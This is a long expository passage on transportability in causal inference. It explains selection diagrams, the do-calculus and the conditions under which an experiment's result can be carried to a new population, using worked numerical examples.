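# Transportability: When the Result of an Experiment Can Be Carried to a New Population or Setting

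## What has to be true for an experiment's result to hold somewhere else?

An experiment measures what a treatment did to particular people in a particular place, but the people who want to use the result are usually somewhere else. A health ministry reads a drug trial run in another country, or a school board reads about a teaching method that worked in another city. Transportability theory is the branch of causal inference that deals with applying an experiment's result to a new population or setting. The source setting is the population and conditions of the experiment, and the target setting is the population and conditions for which someone wants an answer. An effect is transportable when researchers can compute it for the target setting from the original experiment and what they can observe in the target setting.

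An effect can be transportable even if its size differs between the source and the target. It could be twice as large in the target, for example, so long as the available information is enough to determine how much larger it is.

### What randomization secures

Each participant in an experiment has two possible outcomes, Y(1) with the treatment and Y(0) without it, but researchers can observe only one. They therefore compare averages instead of individual outcomes. The average treatment effect, E[Y(1)] − E[Y(0)], is the mean outcome if everyone received the treatment minus the mean outcome if no one did. A randomized experiment assigns the treatment by a coin flip or something equivalent, so the two groups differ in age, health and motivation only by chance, and these differences are usually small when the groups are large. The difference between the group means then estimates the average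 treatment effect for the participants.

Random assignment does not determine who takes part in an experiment. Participants volunteer, live near the clinic or meet the entry criteria. In *Experimental and Quasi-Experimental Designs for Research*, Campbell and Stanley (1963) distinguished internal from external validity, terms that Campbell had introduced in 1957 and that researchers still use. Internal validity concerns whether the treatment made a difference in this experiment. External validity concerns the populations, settings, treatments and measurements to which the effect generalizes. They called internal validity the minimum needed to interpret any experiment, and they thought the question of external validity could never be answered completely.

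One of their examples of a failure of internal validity is a 1940 classroom study in which France fell while the students were reading Nazi propaganda. The students' attitudes shifted, probably more because of the news than the reading. A randomized comparison group would have heard the same news, so comparing the two groups would have removed its effect. But the comparison would not have shown how students respond to propaganda in a quieter year.

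External validity depends on how participants entered the sample, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains. Randomness in sampling participants is separate from randomness in assigning treatment. If researchers drew participants at random from a population, the result would extend to that population, within sampling error. But random sampling is often impractical in clinical trials, according to *Interpreting Randomized Controlled Trials*, and even a random sample of one population would not guarantee that the result holds in another.

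Generalizing a result means extending it to the population from which the participants came, while transporting it means extending it to a population that is at least partly separate. *Transporting* (Webster-Clark, Breskin and colleagues, 2025) points out that the 1988 report of the Physicians' Health Study, an American trial of aspirin in male doctors, raised both questions: whether aspirin would also benefit doctors who had not joined the trial, and whether it would benefit American men who were not doctors. The second question is about transporting because men who were not doctors could not have ended up in the study, whereas any eligible doctor might have.

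The two tasks are hard to separate in practice because source and target populations usually overlap in part. In *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research*, Adamson, Liu and colleagues (2026) treat them as points on a continuum with closely related calculations. Whether the trial includes the kinds of people found in the target population matters more for the calculation. *A Critical Review of Methods for Real-World Applications to Generalize or Transport* (2022) gives the example of a breast cancer regimen tested only in patients with Stage 3 disease and then considered for patients with Stage 2. If stage changes how well the regimen works, researchers cannot learn by how much from a trial with no Stage 2 patients.

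### Which differences matter

An experiment's result may not hold in a new population if the two populations differ in effect modifiers, which are characteristics that the size of the treatment's effect depends on. Most differences between populations are not of this kind and don't affect whether the result holds.

Suppose a training course raises weekly earnings by $10 for people under 40 and by $30 for people over 40. In a source town where 80% of the participants are under 40, the average effect is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = $14. In a target town where only 40% are under 40, it is 0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 30 = $22. The course and its effect on each age group are the same in both towns, so the averages differ only because the mix of ages does. If the towns also had different shares of left-handed people, that would change the average effect only if the course worked differently for them. Age would not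 have mattered either if both towns had the same mix of ages.

A characteristic threatens the transfer only if it influences how people respond to the treatment and is distributed differently in the source and target. *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials* (2026) gives the same two conditions for an unmeasured variable to undermine a transfer. Webster-Clark and colleagues conclude that analysts transporting a difference in risk need to adjust only for variables that meet both conditions. Adjusting for other variables as well can make the estimate less precise.

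*The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) traces most worries about external validity to effects that vary between units. If the effect were the same for everyone, a result from any sample would hold elsewhere. In medicine, effects often vary between patients. The Coronary Artery Surgery Study compared bypass surgery with drug treatment, and *Generalizing Conditional Average Treatment Effects From Nested Randomized Trials to Trial‐Eligible Individuals* reports that a previous heart attack and how well the left ventricle pumped were key modifiers of the effect on mortality. A hospital whose patients have weaker hearts than the trial's patients should therefore not expect the same average effect.

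The correction can raise or lower the estimated benefit. Zou, Schwartz and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Propensity Score Predictive Inference for Extending Trial Findings to Target Populations*, used a trial of depression care in 150 patients who had recently had a heart attack or a related emergency to estimate the benefits for two target populations from a large national collection of health records. The estimated benefits in both populations were larger than those in the trial. These estimates assume that the measured characteristics capture every relevant difference between the trial's patients and those in the target populations, which Zou and colleagues say generally cannot be verified from the data.

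### Four things that can differ

So far this section has covered only changes in the people. Campbell and Stanley's definition of external validity covers settings, treatments and measurements as well as people, and they listed four threats to it that roughly correspond to these four items.

An experiment's result may not hold for other people if the process that selected the participants also selected for a strong or weak response to the treatment. The units studied can also be systems or, in research on language models, individual documents in a model's training data. *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (2026) states the same condition for documents: an average effect over many documents holds for a particular document only if that document's own effect equals the average.

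The treatment may also differ, even if it has the same name. A course may work less well when overworked staff teach it to everyone than when its inventors teach it to volunteers. On this point, Campbell and Stanley were concerned with experiments that give the same people several treatments in turn. The effects of the earlier treatments persist, so the experiment measures the effect of the last treatment on people who have already had the others.

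Many experiments test participants beforehand, and the test may make them more or less responsive to the treatment. A weigh-in before a diet programme might prompt some people to eat less, and the programme might then work differently on them than on people who were never weighed. An experiment may also measure one outcome, such as test scores in June, when the decision depends on another, such as employment ten years later.

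The last factor is the surroundings, which include the experiment itself. People who know that someone is studying them may behave differently, and Campbell and Stanley note that even a microphone on the desk can change how a group interacts. A single trial may also not show how its surroundings change the effect. A trial with both young and old participants provides evidence about the influence of age, but if it all took place in one city in one year, it provides none about the influence of the city or the year. That knowledge has to come from other experiments or from an argument about mechanisms.

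### Causal diagrams

Judging which differences matter for an effect requires a view of what causes what, which a causal diagram can record. Each variable is a point, and an arrow from one point to another means that the first variable directly affects the second. A dashed arc with a head at each end represents an unmeasured common cause. The arrows and arcs left out of the diagram matter most. Leaving out the arrow from A to B amounts to claiming that changing A, with all else held fixed, would not change B, while leaving out the arc between them amounts to claiming that they have no unmeasured common cause.

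This hypothetical example has three variables: a drug X, recovery Y and age Z. Age affects both who takes the drug (Z → X) and who recovers (Z → Y), and the drug affects recovery (X → Y). Half the population is old, and 80% of the old and 20% of the young choose to take the drug. The figures below use invented recovery rates.

| | With the drug | Without it | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
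| Young people | 80% | 60% | +20 |
| Old people | 40% | 20% | +20 |
| Those who chose the drug, against those who did not | 48% | 52% | −4 |
| Everyone takes it, against no one | 60% | 40% | +20 |

The drug helps at every age, but people who take it recover less often than people who don't, because most of those who take it are old. The third row gives P(y | x), the chance of recovery among people observed to have X = x. The fourth gives P(y | do(x)), the chance of recovery if an intervention set X to x for the whole population. On the diagram, do(x) means deleting every arrow that points into X and fixing X at x. A randomized experiment does the same thing physically, because it assigns the treatment by coin flip, so the treatment's usual causes no longer affect it (Hünermund and Bareinboim, 2023, *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics*).

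Sometimes analysts can recover the fourth row without an experiment. If age is the only common cause, they can compare like with like inside each age group and then average over the ages in the population:

P(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | x, z) P(z)

With the drug, this gives 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.6, as in the table. In this example, age distorts the naive comparison but does not modify the effect, which is 20 points for both young and old. A town of pensioners would therefore have lower recovery rates but the same average treatment effect.

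The general rule for which comparisons are safe is called d-separation. A path between two variables is any chain of arrows that links them, whichever way the arrows point. The path X ← Z → Y carries an association between the drug (X) and recovery (Y) that the drug did not cause. Conditioning on Z, which means looking within groups that share the same value of Z, blocks this path. Conditioning on M also blocks the path X → M → Y, which is a mistake if the aim is to measure the drug's whole effect.

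The rule reverses at a collider, a variable where two arrows meet head to head, such as C in A → C ← B. The path through C starts out blocked, and conditioning on C, or on anything C affects, opens it. *External Validity* (Pearl and Bareinboim, 2014) illustrates this with two coin tosses. The tosses are independent, but once a witness reports that at least one came up tails, a head on the first implies a tail on the second.

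A set of variables blocks a path if the path contains either a variable in the set with an arrow leaving it along the path, or a collider that is not in the set and has no effects in the set. If the set blocks every path between two variables, it d-separates them, and they are statistically independent within groups that share the same values of the set's variables. This holds whatever the strength or mathematical form of the effects the arrows represent.

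Adjusting for more variables is not always safer, because some may be colliders. Hünermund and Bareinboim consider the effect of a college degree on earnings. A degree affects occupation, and unmeasured traits affect both occupation and earnings, so occupation is a collider. Comparing only people in the same occupation opens a path through those traits and introduces bias. Comparing two settings requires the same care, and the only addition to the diagram is a marker on each mechanism that may differ between them.

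### Threats and licences

Pearl and Bareinboim complained in the same paper that the literature on external validity had consisted mainly of threats, explanations of what might go wrong when a result is applied elsewhere. It rarely offered what they called licensing assumptions, formal conditions that would justify the transfer. They gave three reasons. First, someone who cites threats looks prudent, while someone who looks for licensing assumptions risks seeming to endorse them. Second, an explicit assumption attracts criticism because it helps readers imagine how it could fail, so researchers "declare threats in public and make assumptions in private." Third, assumptions require a formal language to define environments and the differences between them, while threats can be described in plain English.

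The complaint fits Campbell and Stanley's checklist better than it fits the statistics of 2014. By then, statisticians had published methods for reweighting trial samples and stated the conditions those methods require. Pearl and Bareinboim cite some of that work in a footnote but treat it as a separate problem, that of how researchers draw samples from a single population. Still, the distinction between threats and assumptions is useful. Readers can do little with a threat such as "the participants were volunteers" except worry. They can do more with the assumption that volunteers and non-volunteers of the same age and health respond alike on average. Critics can dispute it with evidence, and anyone who accepts it can use it in estimating the effect among non-volunteers.

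The assumptions also have to match the kind of inference being made. Cinelli and Bareinboim (2019), in *Generalizability in Causal Inference*, describe every inference as a leap: from a sample to the population behind it, from observed behaviour to the result of an intervention, or from several populations to the effect in a new one. A very large trial makes the leap from sample to population safe, but it doesn't help carry the effect to a new population.

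The kind of answer researchers can get depends on how much they are willing to assume. If a diagram shows where the settings differ, the answer may be a formula that combines the results of the original experiment with observations from the target setting. If the relevant characteristics were recorded in both places, and the trial included every kind of person found in the target population, the answer can be a set of weights that makes the trial sample resemble that population. If some of those characteristics were not measured, the data may support only a range of possible effects. If many sites have run the same experiment and nothing known in advance distinguishes the next site from them, their results can be pooled to predict the effect there, with a margin of error. The remaining option is to ask knowledgeable people to forecast the new result and score their forecasts once it is known.

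## How can a causal diagram decide whether an effect carries over?

Two settings rarely differ in everything. New Yorkers may be older on average than people in Los Angeles, while a drug acts on a 70-year-old in the same way in both cities. A selection diagram records this kind of judgement by adding a square node, labelled S, to a causal diagram, with arrows to each variable whose mechanism may differ between the source and the target. The analyst can then often use d-separation and a little algebra to tell whether the source experiment and observations from the target are enough to determine the target effect.

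### Selection nodes

A variable's mechanism consists of the rule by which its direct causes fix its value and the distribution of the unmeasured background factors that also influence it. Pearl and Bareinboim start from a causal diagram that both settings share and add an arrow from a selection node to a variable whenever either the rule or the distribution might differ between the settings. An analyst who is unsure adds the arrow, since it means only that a difference is possible.

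A variable with no incoming selection arrow is assumed to have the same mechanism in both settings, as *Transportable Causal Effect Estimation across Networks under Interference* (2026) states in its definition. The variable's distribution may still differ. For example, suppose no selection node points at recovery, and age and treatment are recovery's only direct causes in the diagram. Recovery rates can still differ between the cities because one has older residents, but people of the same age who receive the same treatment must have the same chance of recovering in both cities.

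Selection nodes can represent drastic differences between settings. Pearl and Bareinboim (2011), in *Transportability of Causal and Statistical Relations*, allow a selection node to remove an arrow, so that the treatment affects the outcome in the source but not in the target. If an analyst pointed a selection node at every variable, no mechanism would be known to be the same in both settings, and the experiment would contribute nothing to the answer.

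In the notation, P stands for probabilities in the source and P* for probabilities in the target. Setting S to the value s* picks out the target, so

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*)

This treats a move between cities as conditioning on one more variable. The experiment in the source city provides terms that contain do(x) but not s*, and observational data from the target city provide terms that contain s* but not do(x). The effect is transportable if the analyst can rewrite the right-hand side using only these two kinds of term.

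### Age

In Pearl and Bareinboim's first example, researchers run a randomized trial in Los Angeles and estimate the effect of a treatment X on an outcome Y in each age group Z. They want to know the effect in New York, where people are older. Suppose the treatment raises the chance of recovery by 2 percentage points for the young and 10 for the old. These figures, and those in the examples below, are invented. Los Angeles is 70% young and 30% old, so the average effect there is 0.7 × 2 + 0.3 × 10 = 4.4 points. New York is 40% young and 60% old, so the average effect there is 0.4 × 2 + 0.6 × 10 = 6.8 points.

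The general form of this calculation is the transport formula

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z)

The first factor comes from the Los Angeles trial and the second from New York's age statistics. The 6.8 points is the difference between the formula's results with and without the treatment. Demographers have made adjustments like this for more than a century. The diagram adds an account of what must be true for the age-specific effects to be the same in both cities.

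In the diagram, age affects both who takes the treatment and who recovers (Z → X and Z → Y), the treatment affects recovery (X → Y), and a dashed arc between X and Y allows for unmeasured common causes. The only selection node points to age (S → Z).

The derivation uses the do-calculus, three rules that Judea Pearl introduced in 1995 for rewriting expressions that contain do(x). Rule 1 says when an observation is irrelevant and can be dropped:

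P(y | do(x), z, w) = P(y | do(x), w)

This holds if X and W together d-separate Y from Z in the diagram after all arrows into X have been deleted. Rule 2 gives conditions for replacing an intervention with an observation, and rule 3 gives conditions for dropping an intervention altogether. The transport formula then takes five steps:

1. P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x), s*), by the definition of the selection node.
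2. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z, s*) P(z | do(x), s*), by splitting the population into age groups.
3. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | do(x), s*), by rule 1, which removes s* from the first factor.
4. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P(z | s*), by rule 3, because the treatment cannot change anyone's age.
5. = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z), because P(z | s*) is simply the age distribution in New York.

The conclusion depends mainly on step 3. Deleting the arrows into X also deletes the dashed arc, which has an arrowhead at X. The only remaining path from S to Y is S → Z → Y, and conditioning on age blocks it. If a second selection node pointed directly at Y, no conditioning could block its path and the step would fail. Los Angeles's age-specific effects can therefore be used in New York because the diagram has no arrow from S to Y.

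### Language skill as a stand-in for age

Now suppose neither study recorded age, but both recorded language skill. Skill affects neither the treatment nor recovery, but it is correlated with age, which affects both. High skill is more common in New York than in Los Angeles. Researchers may get the wrong answer for New York if they treat skill as they treated age, estimating the effect at each skill level in the trial and reweighting by New York's mix of skills.

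Whether that is right depends on why the cities differ. Suppose both are 70% young and 30% old, and New Yorkers simply learn the skill earlier in life. The effect is still 2 points for the young and 10 for the old.

| | Los Angeles | New York |
|---|---|---|
| Young people with high skill | 80% | 90% |
| Old people with high skill | 40% | 90% |
| All residents with high skill | 68% | 90% |
| Share of young people among the highly skilled | 82% | 70% |
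| Share of young people among the less skilled | 44% | 70% |
| Effect among the highly skilled (points) | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| Effect among the less skilled (points) | 6.5 | 4.4 |
| Average effect (points) | 4.4 | 4.4 |

Reweighting the Los Angeles results by New York's skill mix gives 0.9 × 3.4 + 0.1 × 6.5, or about 3.7 points. The true effect in New York is 4.4 points, the same as in Los Angeles, because the cities have the same age mix and only age changes the response. The Los Angeles result is therefore correct for New York as it stands, and adjusting it for the difference in skill introduces an error.

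The adjustment fails because a given skill level indicates different ages in the two cities. In Los Angeles a person with low skill is probably old, while in New York low skill carries no information about age. The effect at a given skill level in New York is

P*(y | do(x), z) = Σ_age P(y | do(x), age) P*(age | z)

so it changes whenever the relation between age and skill changes, even if nobody's response to the treatment does.

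The diagram gives the same verdict. The selection node points at skill, and the path from it to recovery is S → Z ← age → Y. Skill is a collider on this path, so conditioning on it opens a path that is otherwise blocked. The correct transport formula is therefore

P*(y | do(x)) = P(y | do(x))

with no reweighting at all. Pearl and Bareinboim call an effect that needs no adjustment directly transportable.

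### A variable that the treatment changes

The third example places Z between the treatment and the outcome. Suppose X is a drug that lowers cholesterol, Z is the patient's cholesterol level some months later, and Y is avoiding a heart attack over the following years. The drug also helps in ways that have nothing to do with cholesterol. The Los Angeles trial finds these rates of avoiding a heart attack:

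| | Low cholesterol | High cholesterol |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug | 90% | 70% |
| Without the drug | 85% | 65% |

In Los Angeles, 80% of people on the drug reach low cholesterol, compared with 30% of people not on it. The rate of avoiding a heart attack is therefore 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × 70 = 86% with the drug and 0.3 × 85 + 0.7 × 65 = 71% without it, an effect of 15 points. In New York, only 50% of people on the drug reach low cholesterol, while the figure for people not on it is also 30%. The rate of avoiding a heart attack with the drug is then 80%, and the effect is 9 points.

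The age formula would go badly wrong here. At either cholesterol level, people on the drug do 5 points better than people not on it, so any single set of weights gives an effect of 5 points. That leaves out everything the drug achieves by lowering cholesterol. The weights have to depend on the treatment:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) P*(z | x)

P*(z | x) is the share of New Yorkers at each cholesterol level, calculated separately for those observed to take the drug and those observed not to take it. Researchers can get it from New York's records without waiting years to count heart attacks.

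To reach this formula, the analyst again splits the effect by the values of Z and uses rule 1 to drop s* from the outcome term. The other term is P*(z | do(x)), the effect of the drug on cholesterol in New York. Rule 2 replaces it with P*(z | x), but only if drug-taking and cholesterol have no unmeasured common cause. If health-conscious New Yorkers both take the drug and eat less fat, their records will make the drug's effect on cholesterol look larger than it is. A second trial in New York that measured only cholesterol would avoid this bias but cost more.

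Pearl and Bareinboim connect this example to surrogate endpoints, which researchers measure in place of an outcome that is slow or expensive to observe. Their source and target are the same place at two times. Once researchers find that cholesterol predicts heart disease, manufacturers rush to sell other products that lower it, and both cholesterol levels and the drug's effect on them change. The formula allows for that change, but it assumes that a given cholesterol level still means the same risk of heart disease. If one of the new products lowered cholesterol without protecting the heart, a selection node would have to point at the outcome too, and the formula would no longer apply.

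### The general test

All three examples depend on finding variables that separate the outcome from the selection nodes. Pearl and Bareinboim call a set of variables S-admissible if, together with X, it d-separates Y from every selection node once the arrows into X have been deleted. Their theorem states that if Z is S-admissible, the effect of the treatment at each value of Z is the same in both settings:

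P*(y | do(x), z) = P(y | do(x), z)

If researchers have measured an S-admissible set and the treatment affects nothing in it, they can use the age formula to transport the average effect. Age is S-admissible in the first example. In the second, the empty set is S-admissible but language skill is not, so adding a variable to an S-admissible set can make it no longer S-admissible.

A selection node that points only at the treatment never affects whether a result carries over. Doctors in New York may prescribe the drug more readily than doctors in Los Angeles, or to different patients, but the trial assigned the drug at random, so those habits didn't influence its result, which depends on how people respond to the drug.

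For variables that the treatment does affect, such as cholesterol, the test is recursive: it answers the question about Y by asking the same question about a variable closer to X. The effect on Y is transportable if any of these conditions holds:

- Observations from the target are enough to determine the effect without any experiment.
- Some S-admissible set Z exists, possibly affected by the treatment, and the effect of the treatment on Z is itself transportable.
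- Some set W separates the treatment from the outcome, and the effect of the treatment on W is itself transportable. The analyst then combines that effect with P*(y | w), which comes from observing the target.

Each round moves closer to the treatment, and since the diagram is finite and has no loops, the process must end. Take a training course X that leads people to send more job applications W, which lead to interviews Z, which lead to jobs Y. Suppose the towns differ only in how readily employers grant interviews, so the selection node points at Z, and that applications and interviews have no unmeasured common cause. Interviews are S-admissible, so the problem becomes one of transporting the course's effect on interviews. Applications separate the course from interviews, so it becomes one of transporting the effect on applications, which is the same in both towns. The result is

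P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_z P(y | do(x), z) Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(z | w)

In the new town, researchers need to learn only P*(z | w), which describes how many interviews people get for a given number of applications. They don't need to follow anyone through to getting a job.

The method is useful in practice largely because researchers can use it to decide what to measure before they collect any data. In one of Pearl and Bareinboim's examples, a diagram with seven variables, the formula shows that researchers don't need to measure two of them in either setting.

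The recursive test can miss some transportable effects, but a later algorithm finds them all. The test also allows for the possibility that every variable might modify the effect of every other. An analyst who assumes more than the diagram shows, for instance that the effects of two causes add together, may be able to transport an effect that could not be transported using the diagram alone.

### When no formula exists

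Sometimes the diagram shows that no calculation can carry the effect over. The smallest such diagram has a treatment and an outcome (X → Y), an unmeasured common cause of both, and a selection node pointing at the outcome (S → Y). The common cause confounds any comparison of treated with untreated people in the target, and the source's experiment can't replace that comparison because the outcome arises through a different mechanism there. If there were no common cause, researchers could ignore the experiment and use the target's records alone.

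Bareinboim and Pearl (2012), in *Transportability of Causal Effects*, prove that the effect is not transportable by constructing two models that match on everything researchers could observe but differ on the effect in the target population. Suppose the two populations are Los Angeles and New York. Half the people in each city have a hidden trait, and only they choose the treatment. In Los Angeles, people recover only if they get the opposite of what they would have chosen, so nobody recovers when people choose for themselves, and half of both the treated and control groups recover in a randomized trial. In New York, where people also choose for themselves, the records show that everyone recovers.

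Two rules fit New York's records. Under the first, New Yorkers recover only if they get what they would have chosen, while under the second they recover regardless of what they get. If the city gave everyone the treatment, half would recover under the first rule and all would under the second. The Los Angeles trial can't show which rule is correct because neither applies there, and New York's records can't because everyone in them got what they chose.

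The data do not determine the average treatment effect either. It is zero under both rules, since withholding the treatment from everyone would give the same recovery rates as providing it. Under a third rule, everyone in New York recovers except people who get the treatment without having wanted it. This also fits every observation, but treating everyone instead of no one would lower the recovery rate by 50 percentage points. Larger samples would not narrow the range of possible effects, so researchers would need an experiment in New York or a further assumption.

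### Why the data cannot choose the diagram

The verdicts depend on the diagram being correct, and data on the measured variables may fit several diagrams that call for different formulas. In the trial discussed earlier, the effect was 3.4 points among people with high values of Z and 6.5 among people with low values, and in the hypothetical New York population 90% have high values. If Z itself changes how people respond and only its distribution differs between the populations, the effect in New York is 3.7. If Z is a proxy for unmeasured age and the age mix is the same, the effect is 4.4. Pearl and Bareinboim point out that every distribution of X, Y and Z compatible with Z being a proxy is also compatible with Z being a cause, so data on these variables alone cannot show that Z is a proxy rather than a cause.

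An analyst may know that Z is a proxy and still not know where the selection node belongs. Suppose a survey finds that 56% of New Yorkers have high language skill, compared with 68% of people in Los Angeles. New York could have the same age mix as Los Angeles but fewer people who acquire the skill at each age, in which case the effect in New York is 4.4 points. Or people could acquire the skill at the same rates in both cities while New York is 40% young and 60% old, which also gives 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%. The effect in New York is then 6.8 points. Reweighting by skill gives about 4.8 points, which is wrong in both cases.

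Pearl and Bareinboim warn that two settings can have identical distributions but very different mechanisms. Comparing the trial with New York's records of who took the treatment and how they fared may help, but the results could differ either because New Yorkers respond differently or because the New Yorkers who choose treatment differ from those who don't. Telling these explanations apart requires knowledge from outside the data, such as the age distribution in the census or whether language skill could plausibly affect recovery.

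### Who knows which mechanisms differ?

One objection is that analysts rarely have this knowledge. The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright raised a version of it. A randomized trial is attractive partly because people can trust its result without knowing the causal structure. They argued that if transporting the result requires a complete and correct account of that structure, this advantage disappears as soon as anyone tries to use the result elsewhere.

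Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, argues that accounting for why people take a treatment requires different knowledge from accounting for how populations differ. Randomization deals with the first problem, and selection diagrams deal with the second. Researchers may know nothing about why patients choose a drug but a good deal about how two populations differ. In his example, researchers partly control who enters their trial, so they can defend assumptions about recruitment.

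The distinction is sound, and the age example supports it, since the derivation worked without explaining an unmeasured common cause of treatment and recovery. But recruitment is a favourable example because researchers design it, and it belongs to the sampling problem that Pearl and Bareinboim set aside in their 2014 paper. Nobody designed the differences between Los Angeles and New York, and researchers have no special knowledge of them.

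Pearl also argues that the assumptions are unavoidable. Mathematicians have proved the theory complete, which means that if the theory yields no formula for a given diagram, no other method can produce one without adding assumptions. Critics who find the assumptions too strong therefore cannot avoid them by switching to a method that leaves them unstated. Completeness does not help anyone decide whether a particular arrow belongs in the diagram, because the proof takes the diagram as given.

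In their 2014 paper, Pearl and Bareinboim admitted that selection diagrams require more knowledge than an ordinary causal diagram of a single population, and that analysts may have only part of it. They argued that the analysis is still worth doing because it shows what an analyst would need to know and how much the conclusion depends on that knowledge. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) still describes the standard problem as one in which the analyst knows which mechanisms differ between settings, and the settings share the same variables and the same diagram.

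A more damaging version of the objection concerns how to check the assumptions. Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, discusses the extrapolator's circle, in which learning enough about the target to justify the transfer may mean learning the effect itself, making the original experiment redundant. He criticizes economists who reweight effects by measured characteristics, but the problem applies equally to a missing selection node. Suppose extra tutoring makes smaller classes more effective in one school system, but in another it stigmatizes the pupils who receive it and makes them less confident. Reweighting by the amount of tutoring would then be useless, because tutoring works differently in the two systems. The surest way to discover this difference would be to vary class size and tutoring in the second system, but that experiment would directly reveal the effect of class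 size there.

Researchers can sometimes avoid this circularity. Animal experiments had shown that aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould, causes liver cancer in several species, but species differed in how they metabolized it and how strongly it affected them. People exposed to it also had high rates of liver cancer, but many had hepatitis B, itself a leading cause of the disease. Laboratory studies of human cells helped establish how the mechanism works in humans without exposing anyone to the poison. The philosopher Daniel Steel used this case to argue that researchers need to compare only the stages of a mechanism through which any effect on the outcome must pass.

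Khosrowi doubts that this is enough for most policies, because people had already been exposed to aflatoxin, whereas a new programme has left no traces in the target population. He recommends evidence that economists tend to neglect. Before distributing insecticide-treated bed nets, for instance, researchers could test the insecticide on local mosquitoes and ask residents whether they would sleep under the nets or fish with them. Such answers can be mistaken and will not give the size of the effect. But this kind of evidence suits a selection diagram well, because the diagram requires only a judgement about which mechanisms may differ, not by how much.

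Data can sometimes do part of the job. Lelova, Cooper and Triantafillou (2025), in *Transportability without Graphs*, start from the observation that analysts rarely know the causal graph in practice. They combine a trial from one population with health records from another and look for a set of variables Z that meets two conditions at once. It must be S-admissible, and adjusting for it must remove all confounding from the target's records. If both hold, then

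P(y | do(x), z) = P*(y | x, z)

The equation is testable because its left side comes from the trial and its right side from the records. The method starts by giving each candidate set even odds of meeting both conditions, then measures how well the target's records predict the trial's outcomes. If they predict well, the odds rise. To keep the search manageable, Lelova and colleagues prove that if any such set exists, one lies within the outcome's Markov boundary, the smallest group of variables that makes all the others useless for predicting the outcome. In simulated and partly simulated data, the method detected when transport would introduce bias and gave better estimates of the effect.

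This method uses more data to avoid the problem of indistinguishable diagrams, but it works only in favourable cases. The target population must already use the treatment and record its outcomes, which rules out treatments that are new there. If unmeasured factors confound the records, the method returns no answer, even when an S-admissible set exists and the trial alone would have been enough. It also assumes that confounding in the records never exactly cancels out a real difference between the populations, because the equation would then hold despite both.

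Published studies choose their variables in different ways. Manke-Reimers, Brugger and colleagues (2025), in *When, why and how are estimated effects transported between populations?*, found 64 studies up to December 2024 that had transported an effect using real or simulated data. Only 20 of them set out to answer a practical question rather than develop a method. In one of those 20, a 2019 analysis of two heart-disease trials, Seth Berkowitz and colleagues chose the variables from earlier literature and a selection diagram, and published the causal diagram. In another, the researchers used whatever potential effect modifiers they had measured. In a third, a machine-learning algorithm picked the variables. An algorithm that selects variables by how well they predict could easily have picked language skill.

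## What if the experiments are partial, come from several places, or measure different variables?

Pearl and Bareinboim's recursive test can miss a formula that exists, so when it finds none, an analyst can't tell whether the effect is transportable. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013) solved this problem in *A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* with a procedure called sID. They proved that every formula it returns is correct (soundness) and that it returns a formula whenever one exists (completeness).

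When no formula exists, at least two causal models fit the diagram and all the data but give different values for the target, as in the earlier example of Los Angeles and New York. An extra assumption, such as that all the effects are linear, might still determine the target. The completeness proof assumes the probabilities are known exactly, so it doesn't show how large a trial needs to be.

### Splitting an effect into factors

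In the earlier example, the training course X affects jobs Y through applications W and interviews Z, and the selection node points at interviews. This version adds two unmeasured common causes. Motivation affects both who takes the course and how many applications people send, and charm affects both interviews and job offers.

The earlier formula for this example used the source's chance of getting a job after an interview. That no longer works, because where employers interview almost everyone, interviewees are less charming on average than where employers interview only a few people, so an interview is less likely to lead to a job.

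sID sets the treatment aside and groups the remaining variables, putting two variables together if a chain of dashed arcs connects them. Here applications form one group, and interviews and jobs form another. The effect splits into one factor for each group:

P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w Σ_z P*(w | do(x)) P*(z, y | do(w))

The algorithm then checks whether the source or the target can supply each factor. Motivation confounds the first factor in the target's records, but no selection node points at applications, so the source experiment can supply it. The source can't supply the second factor, because employers there grant interviews differently. The target's records can, because applications have no unmeasured common cause with interviews or jobs. The result is

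P*(y | do(x)) = Σ_w P(w | do(x)) P*(y | w)

Suppose that in the source, the course raises the share of people who send many applications from 40% to 70%. In the target, 50% of those who send many find a job, compared with 20% of those who send few. The course would then raise employment in the target from 32% to 41%.

The recursive test would also find this formula. But Bareinboim and Pearl (2012) give a five-variable diagram where the test fails and the complete procedure succeeds.

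If motivation also made people better at interviews, neither town's data could supply what is missing. Applications, interviews and jobs would form a single group. A mechanism in that group differs between the towns, so the analyst could not use the source's data. Motivation also affects who takes the course, so the target's records could not be used either. sID would stop and return the part of the diagram responsible, called an s-hedge. Bareinboim and Pearl prove that an effect is transportable exactly when the diagram contains no s-hedge for it, so the analyst can use the output to decide where to look for a further experiment or assumption.

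This example shows that an s-hedge need not involve a selection node at the outcome. But if no selection node points at the outcome, the effect of setting all its direct causes at once carries over, whatever else differs between the settings.

### When nobody could randomize the treatment

sID assumes that researchers in the source could have run an experiment on any variable. Bareinboim and Pearl (2013), in *Causal Transportability with Limited Experiments*, drop that assumption and ask what researchers can learn if they could manipulate only some of the variables. They call this z-transportability.

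Their standard example is the effect of cholesterol X on heart failure Y. Nobody can assign people a cholesterol level, but researchers can assign a diet Z. Suppose diet affects the heart only through cholesterol, and unmeasured habits affect diet along with cholesterol and diet along with heart failure. The two populations differ only in what people choose to eat. The derivation takes three steps:

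1. P*(y | do(x)) = P*(y | do(x), do(z)), by rule 3 of the do-calculus, because diet makes no difference once cholesterol is fixed.
2. = P*(y | x, do(z)), by rule 2, because cholesterol and heart failure have no unmeasured common cause among people whose diet was assigned.
3. = P(y | x, do(z)), because assigning the diet overrides the only mechanism that differs between the populations.

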